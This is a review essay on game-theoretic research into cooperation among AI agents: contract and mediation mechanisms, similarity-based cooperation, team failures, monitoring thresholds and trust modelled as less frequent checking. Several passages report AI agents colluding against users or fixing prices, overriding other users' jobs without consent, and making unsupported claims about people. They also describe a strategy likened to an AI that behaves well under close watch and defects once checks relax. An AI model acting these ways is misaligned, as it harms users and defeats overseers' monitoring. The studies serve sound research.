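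Even when a game has a good equilibrium, the agents have to find it. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that an economist predicting behaviour can list all the equilibria, but a designer has to get every agent to play the same good one. If each agent plays its part in the equilibrium that favours it most, the combination may not be an equilibrium. In experiments they cite, standard learning algorithms learned to defect both in repeated games and in games between programs that could read each other, although both kinds of game have cooperative equilibria.

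Players can also change a game before they play it. In what Deng and Conitzer call disarmament, two sides take turns giving up options, each verifying the other's last step before taking its next. They go in steps because a side that gave up most of its weapons first would be at the other's mercy. Disarmament doesn't always lead to a good outcome, but Deng and Conitzer prove that it can if the sides can also give up the option of choosing between actions at random.

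### Four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this view directly in *CoopEval* by giving six language models the same games under different rules. Each added rule, which they call a cooperation mechanism, leaves players free to act as they would have without it and adds no points to the total.

In the repeated game, two players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and can see their last three rounds. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which CoopEval also uses, a company should try cooperating if it is more than 25% sure that its partner will cooperate for as long as the company does.

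Under reputation, players change partners every round and see what the new partner did before. CoopEval has one version in which players see only the partner's own recent games, and another in which they also see how the partner's past partners, and the partners of those partners, had behaved. The longer record lets players tell whether a defection was cheating or punishment for cheating, which players in Duffy and Ochs's experiment couldn't do.

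Under mediation, players can hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator tests for both companies if both delegate, and skips the tests for a company that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

| | B delegates | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A tests** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A skips the tests** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

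Delegating never brings A less than another choice would, and it brings A more than skipping if B delegates too.

Under contracting, players agree on payments that depend on what each does. Suppose that if one company skips the tests and the other runs them, the company that skips pays the other 1.5. Its payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, and the other company's rises from 0 to 1.5. Testing is now better for each company whatever the other does, as it would be with any payment above 1. This resembles the deposit the companies could leave with a third party, except that the money goes to the victim.

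Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms can support that outcome as an equilibrium of the new game. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. The guarantee is weaker for the shorter reputation record, because players might not want to carry out the punishments that sustain the equilibrium.

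The theorem doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If B always skips the tests, A can't do better than skipping them too, no matter how often they meet. If B refuses to delegate and skips the tests, A gets 1 whether or not it delegates. If B rejects every contract, A's signature has no effect.

But the mechanisms differ in how much trust they require. Under repetition, A has to risk a point to find out whether B will cooperate. Under this mediator, or with a contract that takes effect only when both have signed, A risks nothing, so any chance that B will join is reason enough for A to take part. The details of the design matter. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that players who can only make unilateral promises of payment won't reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

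### What the models did

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, and they ran Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points. They ran every combination of models, games and mechanisms three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

The models played four games:

- The first was the prisoner's dilemma.
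- The second was a smaller version of the quality game above, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and the lower price earns a bonus at the other player's expense.
- The third was a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to hand over money while a partner decides whether to share the returns.
- The fourth was a public goods game for three. Each player can keep one point or contribute it to a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally.

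To combine the games, Tewolde and colleagues put the payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, a score of 0.59 would mean an average of 1.59 points.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.32 | not calculated |
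| Reputation (longer record) | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. When they could sign contracts, the same models with the same instructions got 80% of the way to full cooperation. They gave mostly selfish reasons for their choices under every mechanism, so the rules seem to have changed which choices were rewarded rather than the models' goals.

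The models also had to write the rules themselves. Each proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made delegating to them an equilibrium. A group often needed only one good proposal, and in most games at least one won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time.

Under contracts, individual players' scores differed widely from the average, because payments move points from one player to another. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it could have earned from full cooperation alone, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Contracts also confused the weaker models. In a stag hunt that they ran as a check, contracting was the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen to hunt the stag.

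Reputation did worst, and the longer record made the results even worse, although in theory it should help. Part of the reason is that a player gained little by building a good reputation. The models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, as a shunning rule would require. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

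The ranking, with contracts and mediation ahead of repetition, matches how much trust each mechanism requires. But if the models had been weighing the risk of trusting other players, they should have cooperated more when another round was more likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowers the trust threshold from 43% to 11%, yet cooperation did not change under repetition and fell under reputation. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests instead that some mechanisms are easier to understand. A contract states the new incentives outright, while under a reputation system each player must work out what a history means. That explanation fits the evidence better, and it implies that a clearer reputation system, perhaps with an agreed rule for judging records, could do much better than these two. Tewolde accordingly treats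 the ranking as comparing particular designs, not whole families of mechanisms.

Even a reputation system that works may not be robust. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from everyone to no one.

### Which agents survive

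If people keep using the AI agents that earn the most, the mix of agents will change. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increasing the share of those that earned more than average. After 1,000 steps with no mechanism, GPT-4o had nearly disappeared and the score had fallen from 0.07 to 0.02. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the score rose to almost 1.

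This is because these mechanisms let cooperators withhold cooperation from defectors. Under the mediator above, two models that delegate get 2 each, while a model that skips the tests when paired with a delegating model gets 1. In the simulation, models that couldn't handle the mechanism became less common, and those that remained cooperated with one another. This is good evidence that cooperation under these rules doesn't depend on naive players, but weaker evidence that it would survive a determined attack, because the simulation chose among six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the others.

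Selection can also reward the least cooperative agent, depending on who competes with whom. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and had them contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. Players kept what they had left if the pool reached 120, an average of 20 per player. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroyed all their savings with a known probability.

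All six players share the same pool and the same risk, so whoever contributes least does best in the group, even if that low contribution causes the catastrophe. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents copy others that earn more. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which gave the least relative to the other players in its group. At a 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% when the models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 agents that mixed at random, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always gave exactly its fair share, and this switch already occurred with seven or eight agents.

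In a population with several groups, an agent that ruins its own group falls behind agents in groups that succeeded. If there is only one group, there are no outsiders to overtake that agent. Ten AI companies that all face the same disaster are a single group in this sense. If investors only compare the ten with one another, the company that spends least on safety will look best, whether or not the group as a whole is safe.

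### Cooperating with something similar

None of CoopEval's four mechanisms removes the bad equilibrium, but similarity between the agents might. Two AI agents may run on the same model or on models with similar training, so one agent's decision is evidence about the other's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea. Let *b* be the probability that, if agent A changed its plan, agent B would change its own in the same way.

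If both plan to test and A switches to skipping, A gets 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise, or 3 − 2*b* on average. This is less than the 2 it would get by testing when *b* is above one half. If both plan to skip and A switches to testing, A gets 2 with probability *b* and 0 otherwise, or 2*b* on average. This is more than the 1 it would get by skipping when *b* is above one half. Mutual testing is therefore the only stable outcome when *b* is above one half.

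The argument is controversial because A's choice does not cause B's. Agents that follow causal decision theory count only the effects of a choice, so they will skip the tests even against a near-copy. Those that follow evidential decision theory will test, because they consider what their choice indicates about the world. The bad equilibrium is therefore removed only for agents that use evidential decision theory.

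Kundu and colleagues told each of nine models how similar it was to its partner, from 0% to 100%. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of the models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% upward. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then less as similarity rose, and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Similarity had much less effect in games with more than two players.

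Most models didn't account for where the score came from. When the researchers said that it measured how similar the two models' answers about coin tosses or die rolls were, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, recognised it as meaningless. Even those two sometimes cooperated when the meaningless score was 100%. Models also tended to overestimate how similar they were after reading each other's explanations. A dishonest agent could exploit both weaknesses by inventing a high score.

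The measure of similarity therefore matters a great deal. The models averaged 1.73 points in the prisoner's dilemma when Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity scores from the models' real answers to moral questions, but only 1.02 when the scores came from very hard exam questions, on which the models' answers differed widely.

Rules that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might work together against their users. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of firms that set prices with AI. If the firms' algorithms learn to keep prices high together, customers pay cartel prices even if nobody at the firms agreed to form a cartel. Much the same conditions that sustain cooperation between developers on safety would also let them fix prices, so a designer has to ask who would be harmed by the cooperation.

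### Failures without distrust

In the games discussed so far, agents mostly fail to cooperate because they gain more by defecting. Two studies from autumn 2026 gave agents more realistic work, and much of what went wrong had other causes.

In Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues' *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), the agents shared one goal by design and none gained by cheating. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements, because catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

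The teams built less safe programs than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

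Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice harm, or to fix the harm they noticed, because each kept to its own part. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found a problem and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less of the difference on the news task.

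Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that even ten companies with complete trust in one another could neglect a shared risk if each took care of its own systems and nobody was responsible for how those systems interact.

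*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different users and had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. On the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result even though they could message each other, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

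These users did have competing interests, so distrust could have been the cause. But most of the failures that Paliskara and colleagues describe don't look like distrust:

- Many agents never acted. As teams on the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%.
- Agents missed messages. When assistants arranged a group order or booking, the agent that finalised it had almost always been sent the key request, but it had the request in view only 47–67% of the time.
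- Nobody set priorities. Separate agents that shared a queue for software changes rarely put the most valuable changes first, while the coordinator nearly always did.

Some of the behaviour was closer to conflict. On the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and none for Opus 5. Agents usually achieved more in total in runs with such interference than in other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because they were stopping less important jobs. In the group bookings, agents overrode another user's request in 65–77% of runs. The Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs. Paliskara and colleagues don't establish that either behaviour caused the poor results, but both would give agents good reason to distrust one another later.

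Simple changes to the rules often worked. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams gave urgent patients an appointment in time, and rebooked the patients they displaced, in 70.5% of cases. This rose to 95.3% with clearer instructions about booking and about acting on information from other callers, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. For the group bookings, the researchers reran failed runs with a rule that no agent could finalise an order while it had unread messages. With the rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when rerun, compared with 46% without it.

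This supports the view that rules decide the outcome, but it also means that the rules need to do more than deter cheating, because a contract that makes cheating unprofitable would not have helped an agent that hadn't read its messages.

### The instruction to be selfish

CoopEval's models defected in the plain games, but the researchers had told them to maximise their own points, so they may only have been following instructions. Huynh and colleagues used the contribution game described above to test how much such an instruction matters. When the risk of catastrophe is zero, contributing is a waste because there is nothing to prevent. The table shows how many of their 40 units players contributed on average.

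| Model | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, told only own payoff matters | 10% risk, told the same | 90% risk, told the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When no goal was stated, four of the five models contributed even when it couldn't help anyone. Three of those four mostly or almost entirely stopped when told that only their own payoff mattered. More neutral wording alone had little effect, so the change came from the stated goal. The objection is therefore partly right, because CoopEval's score of 0.07 comes from models that were told to be selfish, and models without that instruction may well cooperate more.

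But the contributions without a stated goal don't show that models are cooperative by nature either. At a 10% risk, a group that contributes nothing keeps an average of 36 units per player, while one that reaches the target keeps 20, so contributing leaves both the group and each player worse off on average. Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units after being told that only their own payoff mattered. Strong aversion to risk could explain that, but not the contributions at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models may choose an equal split simply out of habit or because it is an obvious choice. When the researchers asked separately which strategy earned more, three of the models mostly answered correctly but still played as before.

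The instruction to be selfish in CoopEval also makes its positive results more convincing. Tewolde argues that on an open platform nobody can assume that every agent has the same moral instructions. A company's agents will probably have orders to serve the company. If contracts and mediators produce cooperation even among agents told to be selfish, that cooperation doesn't depend on the agents' good character.

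### Older, newer and more thoughtful models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes language models as "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma, but it discusses older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may be less cooperative because they reason before they act. Tewolde cites Li and Shirado, who found that models trained for stronger reasoning cooperate less, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who found that reasoning models free-ride in repeated public goods games.

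Reasoning can't fully explain the defection, because two newer models in CoopEval that were not built or set to reason, Qwen and one version of Gemini, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. Whatever the cause, the shift toward defection in newer models is evidence against the hope that more capable models will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without help. But the same newer models handled contracts and mediators much better than GPT-4o did, so the shift isn't evidence against cooperation in general.

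The models in CoopEval date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. Kundu and colleagues repeated the simplest part of the experiment, a single prisoner's dilemma with no mechanism, on a mostly newer set that included DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Eight of the nine models defected essentially every time, and the exception was again GPT-4o. The two studies share two authors and a similar method, so they are not fully independent. The finding that selfish models defect without a mechanism is still fairly secure, but the ranking of the four mechanisms rests on one study because nobody seems to have repeated that comparison on newer models.

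### Whether games predict conduct

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that another prisoner's dilemma experiment is unlikely to be helpful. Current models react strongly to how a question is framed, and they have probably read about the classic games in training. They are also not very good at pursuing goals, so a model may cooperate out of incompetence, which would be falsely reassuring. Finally, a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere.

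Huynh and colleagues' results support the point about incompetence. In Qwen's groups, players contributed their share for nine rounds and then almost all stopped in the tenth, so the groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Every group would have reached it if each player had repeated its previous move. Players stopped just as often when their contributions were no longer needed as when they were, so they were hardly making a strategic choice to defect.

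The foundation proposes studying particular properties of agents instead, such as whether they keep commitments even when doing so leaves them worse off and how well they judge whom to trust, then using whole games to check predictions based on those properties. That seems sensible, but the existing experiments still have value. These doubts apply less to comparisons between mechanisms than to claims about how cooperative models are, because the models and games stay the same and only the rules change. If models recognise the prisoner's dilemma from their training, for example, they recognise it with or without a contract. The exact scores may still not carry over to real negotiations.

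### Who enforces the rules

The hardest objection to answer is that someone has to enforce the rules. In CoopEval, the researchers' software enforced every contract, ran the chosen mediator as described and reported past moves correctly. The models could therefore cooperate without trusting one another at all, as long as they could rely on the software. This is consistent with Hobbes's argument that covenants work only when a common power enforces them.

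A defender can reply that agents often build such arrangements themselves, as the villagers of Törbel and the members of cartels did. CoopEval's models also wrote and approved their own contracts. Approving a contract is much easier than cooperating without one, because a player that signs alone loses nothing, but this is true only if both sides believe that somebody will enforce the contract. Repetition is the one mechanism in CoopEval that needs no outside enforcer, and before selection it got the models a little more than halfway to full cooperation. Even then, each player could see exactly what its partner had done.

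## How much monitoring a large group needs

Ten AI companies would know less about one another than the players in CoopEval knew about their partners, and thousands of AI agents trading with strangers would know even less. The argument that self-interest sustains cooperation therefore depends on how often somebody notices a defection, and on whether defections become harder to notice as a group grows.

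### The detection threshold

Suppose A and B play the usual prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, and B uses grim trigger but notices each defection only with probability *x* and never learns of the ones it misses. A gains one point by defecting. If B notices, A loses one point in every later round, which is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points to A now. A therefore gains nothing on average by defecting if 9*x* ≥ 1, so the lowest chance of detection that deters A is one in nine, or about 11% per round. The threshold is the same if A plans to defect in every round, because each new defection has the same odds and payoffs.

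For other discount factors the threshold is (1 − *δ*)/*δ*. This is the same as the trust threshold for grim trigger, because in both cases A weighs one point now against some chance of a point in every later round.

Two patient agents evidently need very little monitoring. B could check A in only one round out of nine, as long as A never knew which round B would check.

### False alarms

That calculation assumes that B never accuses A wrongly. Let *f* be the chance that a round in which nobody cheats sets off the punishment anyway, and let *x* now be the chance that a round in which A cheats does so. Because cooperation will eventually end by accident, staying in it is worth only 1/(0.1 + 0.9*f*) points more than being punished, instead of 10. Cheating raises the chance of punishment by *x* − *f*. So A stays honest if

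0.9(*x* − *f*)/(0.1 + 0.9*f*) ≥ 1, which simplifies to *x* ≥ 11% + 2*f*.

Each percentage point of false alarms raises the threshold by two points, one because A can be punished even when honest and the other because A has less future cooperation to lose.

More sophisticated strategies handle noise better than grim trigger, but only up to a limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) prove in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* that in any equilibrium, a player's average gain from defecting can't exceed the square root of the product of *δ*/(1 − *δ*), the variance of the player's payoff, and a measure of how much a defection changes what others observe. One of their examples has the same gains and losses as the game used here. If each signal about a player's move is right only 55% of the time and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9, their inequality implies that both players cooperate less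 than half the time.

Suppose each member of a larger group gets 2 a round if everyone tests, 1 if everyone skips, and 3 if it alone skips. Each honest member has a 1% chance per round of being wrongly accused, and any accusation ends cooperation for the whole group. With ten members, about 90% of rounds pass without a false accusation, and the arrangement works if the monitoring catches a real defector at least 24% of the time. With 100 members, only 37% of rounds pass without one, so cooperation would last less than two rounds on average, and the arrangement would fail even if the monitoring caught every real defector. At this discount factor, it can't work in any group larger than 58.

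The obvious fix is to wait for several accusations in the same round before punishing anyone. The next table gives the best such rule for each group size, generously assuming that monitoring always catches a real defector.

| Members | Accusations that trigger punishment | Lowest discount factor that deters cheating | Expected rounds of play at that factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 2 |
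| 100 | 2 or 3 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 20 or 21 | 0.9997 | about 3,900 |

A group of 1,000 gets about ten false accusations in a normal round. If it punishes at ten accusations, it will often punish honest members. If it waits for 20, one extra accusation will rarely trigger punishment, so a member who cheats takes almost no risk.

Targeted punishment avoids the problem. If only the accused member drops to 1 point a round, while the others carry on, *f* is 1% and the threshold is 13%, whatever the size of the group. Permanent exclusion is still harsh, because false accusations would eventually exclude every honest member too, after 100 rounds on average. A fine is milder. If monitoring catches half of all defections, a fine of 2.05 points is enough to deter cheating, and an honest member loses an average of only about 0.02 points a round.

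### Information per member

These examples use one kind of monitoring, but Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, ask what any kind could achieve. In their model, each member's outcome depends on their action and on luck, which is independent across members. The group then sees some signal of the outcomes. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the signal by its channel capacity, a quantity from information theory, which here is the most that one round's signal can reduce uncertainty about all the members' outcomes. Dividing it by the number of members gives the information per member.

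They prove that cooperation is impossible if information per member is much smaller than 1 − *δ*, their measure of impatience. Members then behave almost as if they would never meet again. When members' luck is independent, the total information in the signal is limited, so the more it reveals about one member, the less it can reveal about the rest. A member whose action barely affects the signal has little reason to behave well.

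Sugaya and Wolitzky show that, for a given discount factor, the information a group needs to sustain cooperation grows in proportion to its size. This result depends on members sometimes defecting by accident. Without accidents, a single yes-or-no signal of whether somebody defected could sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because it would be "yes" only when somebody chose to defect. But if each of 1,000 members defects by accident 1% of the time, a round without an accident happens about once in 23,000 rounds. The signal is then "yes" in nearly every round, so one deliberate defection almost never changes it.

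Whether a large group can cooperate depends heavily on what its members observe. Firms that see only the market price, or fishers who see only how depleted the fishery is, share one signal however many of them there are. To cooperate, they need patience, measured by 1/(1 − *δ*), that grows at least in proportion to their number. On eBay or Airbnb, by contrast, each seller or host has a separate rating, so total information grows with membership and size alone is not an obstacle. AI developers whose arrangement relied on a single measure, such as the industry's total number of accidents, would face the same constraint as the fishers.

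Sharing reports more widely can't make up for having too few, because the theorem still applies even if a neutral mediator sees every signal and privately advises each member.

There are two important ways around the theorem. It limits the average member's incentive, so a group can cooperate on little information if only a few members are tempted. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller who might cut quality and many buyers who have no reason to cheat, where watching the seller is enough. The theorem also sets no limit on group size if members' luck isn't independent at all. (It also assumes that every member is rational, so it leaves out the unconditional defectors who ruin cooperation in large anonymous groups.)

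### Random audits

A group can deter cheating without watching every member all the time. Suppose each member has an 11% chance of being audited in each round, and the auditors never make a mistake and punish only the members they catch. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same 11% chance deters cheating in a group of any size. The number of audits still has to grow with the group, as the theorem requires, from about one a round for ten members to about 111 for 1,000.

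Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no system could do much better than random audits with the same amount of information. Random audits can sustain cooperation if the information per member is much larger than (1 − *δ*) times the logarithm of the group's size, and the impossibility theorem shows that no system can if it is much smaller than 1 − *δ*. The gap between these conditions is small because the natural logarithm is only 2.3 for ten members and 6.9 for 1,000.

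The extra factor arises because their scheme keeps a separate running account of the rewards and penalties each member has earned, based only on that member's own results. When an account reaches its limit, the scheme can no longer motivate that member, and the plan has to change for everybody. A larger group has more accounts, so one is more likely to reach its limit, and the group needs a bit more information or patience as a safety margin.

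### Why punishing everyone fails

Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow because each would see that his failure meant "the abandoning of the whole project". Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this threat is nearly useless in a large group. If the only punishment falls on all members together, cooperation requires 1/(1 − *δ*) to grow exponentially with the number of members, which is why the discount factor in the last table rises so steeply. Better monitoring of outcomes doesn't help, because a group that punishes collectively can only decide each round whether to punish everyone or no one, even if it sees every member's outcome perfectly.

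Targeted punishment remains far more effective even when information is scarce. A group that can carry out only a few audits does better to audit randomly chosen members and penalise only those members than to estimate how the group as a whole is behaving.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of a large group that works this way is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. The federation monitors each member's sales. A producer who breaks the rules may have his sugar shack searched and his syrup impounded, and can face fines, legal action and eventually the loss of his farm. They point out that fear of starting a price war doesn't seem to be why the producers obey.

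The case supports them on targeting, but it isn't an example of cooperation without a ruler, because the government authorizes the cartel and a private group of producers couldn't seize anybody's farm. Ostrom's villages are better evidence that a group can target its penalties by itself, though they were much smaller.

### Group size in the laboratory

Larger groups have a second problem that better monitoring doesn't solve. If one defector is enough to end cooperation, as in the stag hunt, each member needs more confidence in every other member as the group grows. With a discount factor of 0.9 and members choosing independently, the trust threshold rises from 11% in a pair to 78% in a group of ten and 98% in a group of 100.

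Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues tested this in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2024), using the payoffs used here, converted to dollars, and a 75% chance of another round. Each player learned only whether all the others had cooperated. In pairs, where the threshold is 33%, about 50% of experienced players cooperated in the first round. In groups of four, where it is 69%, only 3.5% did.

An arrangement that can survive some defectors may be harder to start. Boczoń and colleagues found less cooperation in groups of four where any two members had to cooperate than in pairs where both did. Each player in the groups of four would rather be one of the two who could defect without harming the group, and the players had no way to settle who that would be. For ten AI companies, tolerating one defector lowers the trust that each needs in the others, but it also gives all ten a reason to want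 to be the defector.

Letting players talk raised cooperation much more than any change in the rules did. In a version where fewer than 1% of players had cooperated at first, free chat before play raised first-round cooperation to 95%, and cooperation was still 80% in later rounds. The effect disappeared when the experimenters lowered the chance of another round until cooperation was barely an equilibrium.

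Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that cooperation declined more gradually with group size in games that ran continuously for a minute on average. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and the payoffs kept the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation the same for every group size. Average cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. With practice, pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more, but groups of four or more didn't. When players could also choose intermediate levels of cooperation, they cooperated much less. This is a bad sign for safety testing, because a company can always do slightly less than it promised.

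In both experiments, players could see that somebody had defected but not who, so they could punish only by defecting against everyone. The signals were perfectly accurate, so false alarms can't explain the decline. The results are good evidence that large groups struggle to cooperate when they can't target defectors and can't talk. Neither experiment tested whether targeting would have sustained cooperation, and Sugaya and Wolitzky list that comparison among the experiments still worth running.

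Larger groups sometimes cooperate more. Martínez-Martínez and Normann review experiments in which people contribute money to a shared pool, mostly for a fixed number of rounds. One experiment with 1,110 participants found that groups of up to 100 contributed more than groups of ten. Another found that going from four members to eight increased contributions when the return on them was low and reduced them when it was high.

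A record that strangers can check may help as well. In Bigoni, Camera and Casari's *Partners or Strangers?*, people could choose between a fixed partner and a larger group of strangers that offered higher potential earnings. Most were reluctant to join the large group, and cooperation collapsed among those who did, except where they developed a stable system of money. A token that someone earned by helping is simple proof to a stranger that this particular person has cooperated before.

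### Clear evidence and forgiveness

More precise monitoring doesn't always increase cooperation in pairs, though in theory it should. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) had pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the signal of each player's move was wrong 20% of the time. In one version the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched if the players had made the same move, so a cooperator who saw two different signals knew that the other player had defected.

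The experimenters chose the payoffs and the 80% chance of another round so that cooperation could be an equilibrium only with the revealing signals. Yet cooperation averaged 79% with independent errors and 78% with revealing signals. With independent errors, players who had cooperated and then saw a bad signal about their partner but not about themselves cooperated again 79% of the time. With revealing signals, where the same observation proved that the partner had cheated, they did so only 33% of the time. The better evidence led to more punishment, and cooperation declined faster from round to round.

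These players had chatted for two minutes before each game, and most of those who received ambiguous signals seem to have cooperated whatever they saw. So the detection threshold poorly predicts how people behave after a friendly conversation. It is a better guide to agents instructed to maximise their own payoff, since such an agent would exploit a partner who forgives every bad signal.

### Trust as a way to save on checking

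Checking on a partner takes time and effort, and between AI developers it can also expose secrets. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a response to these drawbacks. It defines trust as checking a partner less often, so an outsider can measure it without knowing what the agent believes.

In their model, two agents play for 50 rounds on average and must give up points to learn what the other did. In the main case, a check takes away a quarter of what each agent gains per round from mutual cooperation. On the scale used here, two tit-for-tat players, who check every round, would each get 1.75 points a round instead of 2. A trusting strategy starts as tit for tat, but once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates automatically and checks only 25% of the time. This raises its payoff with a cooperative partner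 to about 1.94 points a round. If it detects a defection, it returns to tit for tat permanently.

The model also includes a strategy that exploits this trust by cooperating until checks become rare and then always defecting. Perret and colleagues compare it to an AI system that behaves well while its developers watch closely and pursues other goals once they relax. At a 25% checking rate, the trusting agent catches it after four rounds on average.

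In a simulated population where agents copy whoever earns more, the trusting strategy was the most common in the prisoner's dilemma when checking had a moderate cost. Introducing both the trusting and exploiting strategies raised overall cooperation at every checking cost tested. In the stag hunt, trust made little difference unless agents sometimes defected by mistake. When they did, trust helped in both games, because an agent that isn't checking doesn't retaliate against an accidental defection.

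Checking less often can raise or lower cooperation, depending on the game. When Perret and colleagues cut the checking rate from 25% to 4%, cooperation rose in the stag hunt but fell in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is more to gain by exploiting a trusting partner. Their agents can't adjust how often they check, and they can never trust a partner again once they have stopped.

The model covers only pairs of agents. In a larger group, each member would rather leave the checking to others, so someone needs a reason to do it. Törbel solved this by letting its official keep half of every fine.

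### AI agents that pay to check a teammate

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust between language models in much the same way. Four agents have to escape from a room by giving a four-part password, and each knows the answer to only one part. Each agent starts with four coins. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to check another agent's part by solving the puzzle for that part itself, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Agents who escape keep their remaining coins.

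Three of the agents were copies of the same model. The fourth, D, followed a script that determined when its answer was wrong. Nobody announced D's errors, so the others had to infer them from conflicting answers or from a volunteer's death. Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with copies that remembered nothing, and counted a drop in checking as trust. The table gives the whole team's average number of checks per game, excluding games in which D was wrong.

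| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
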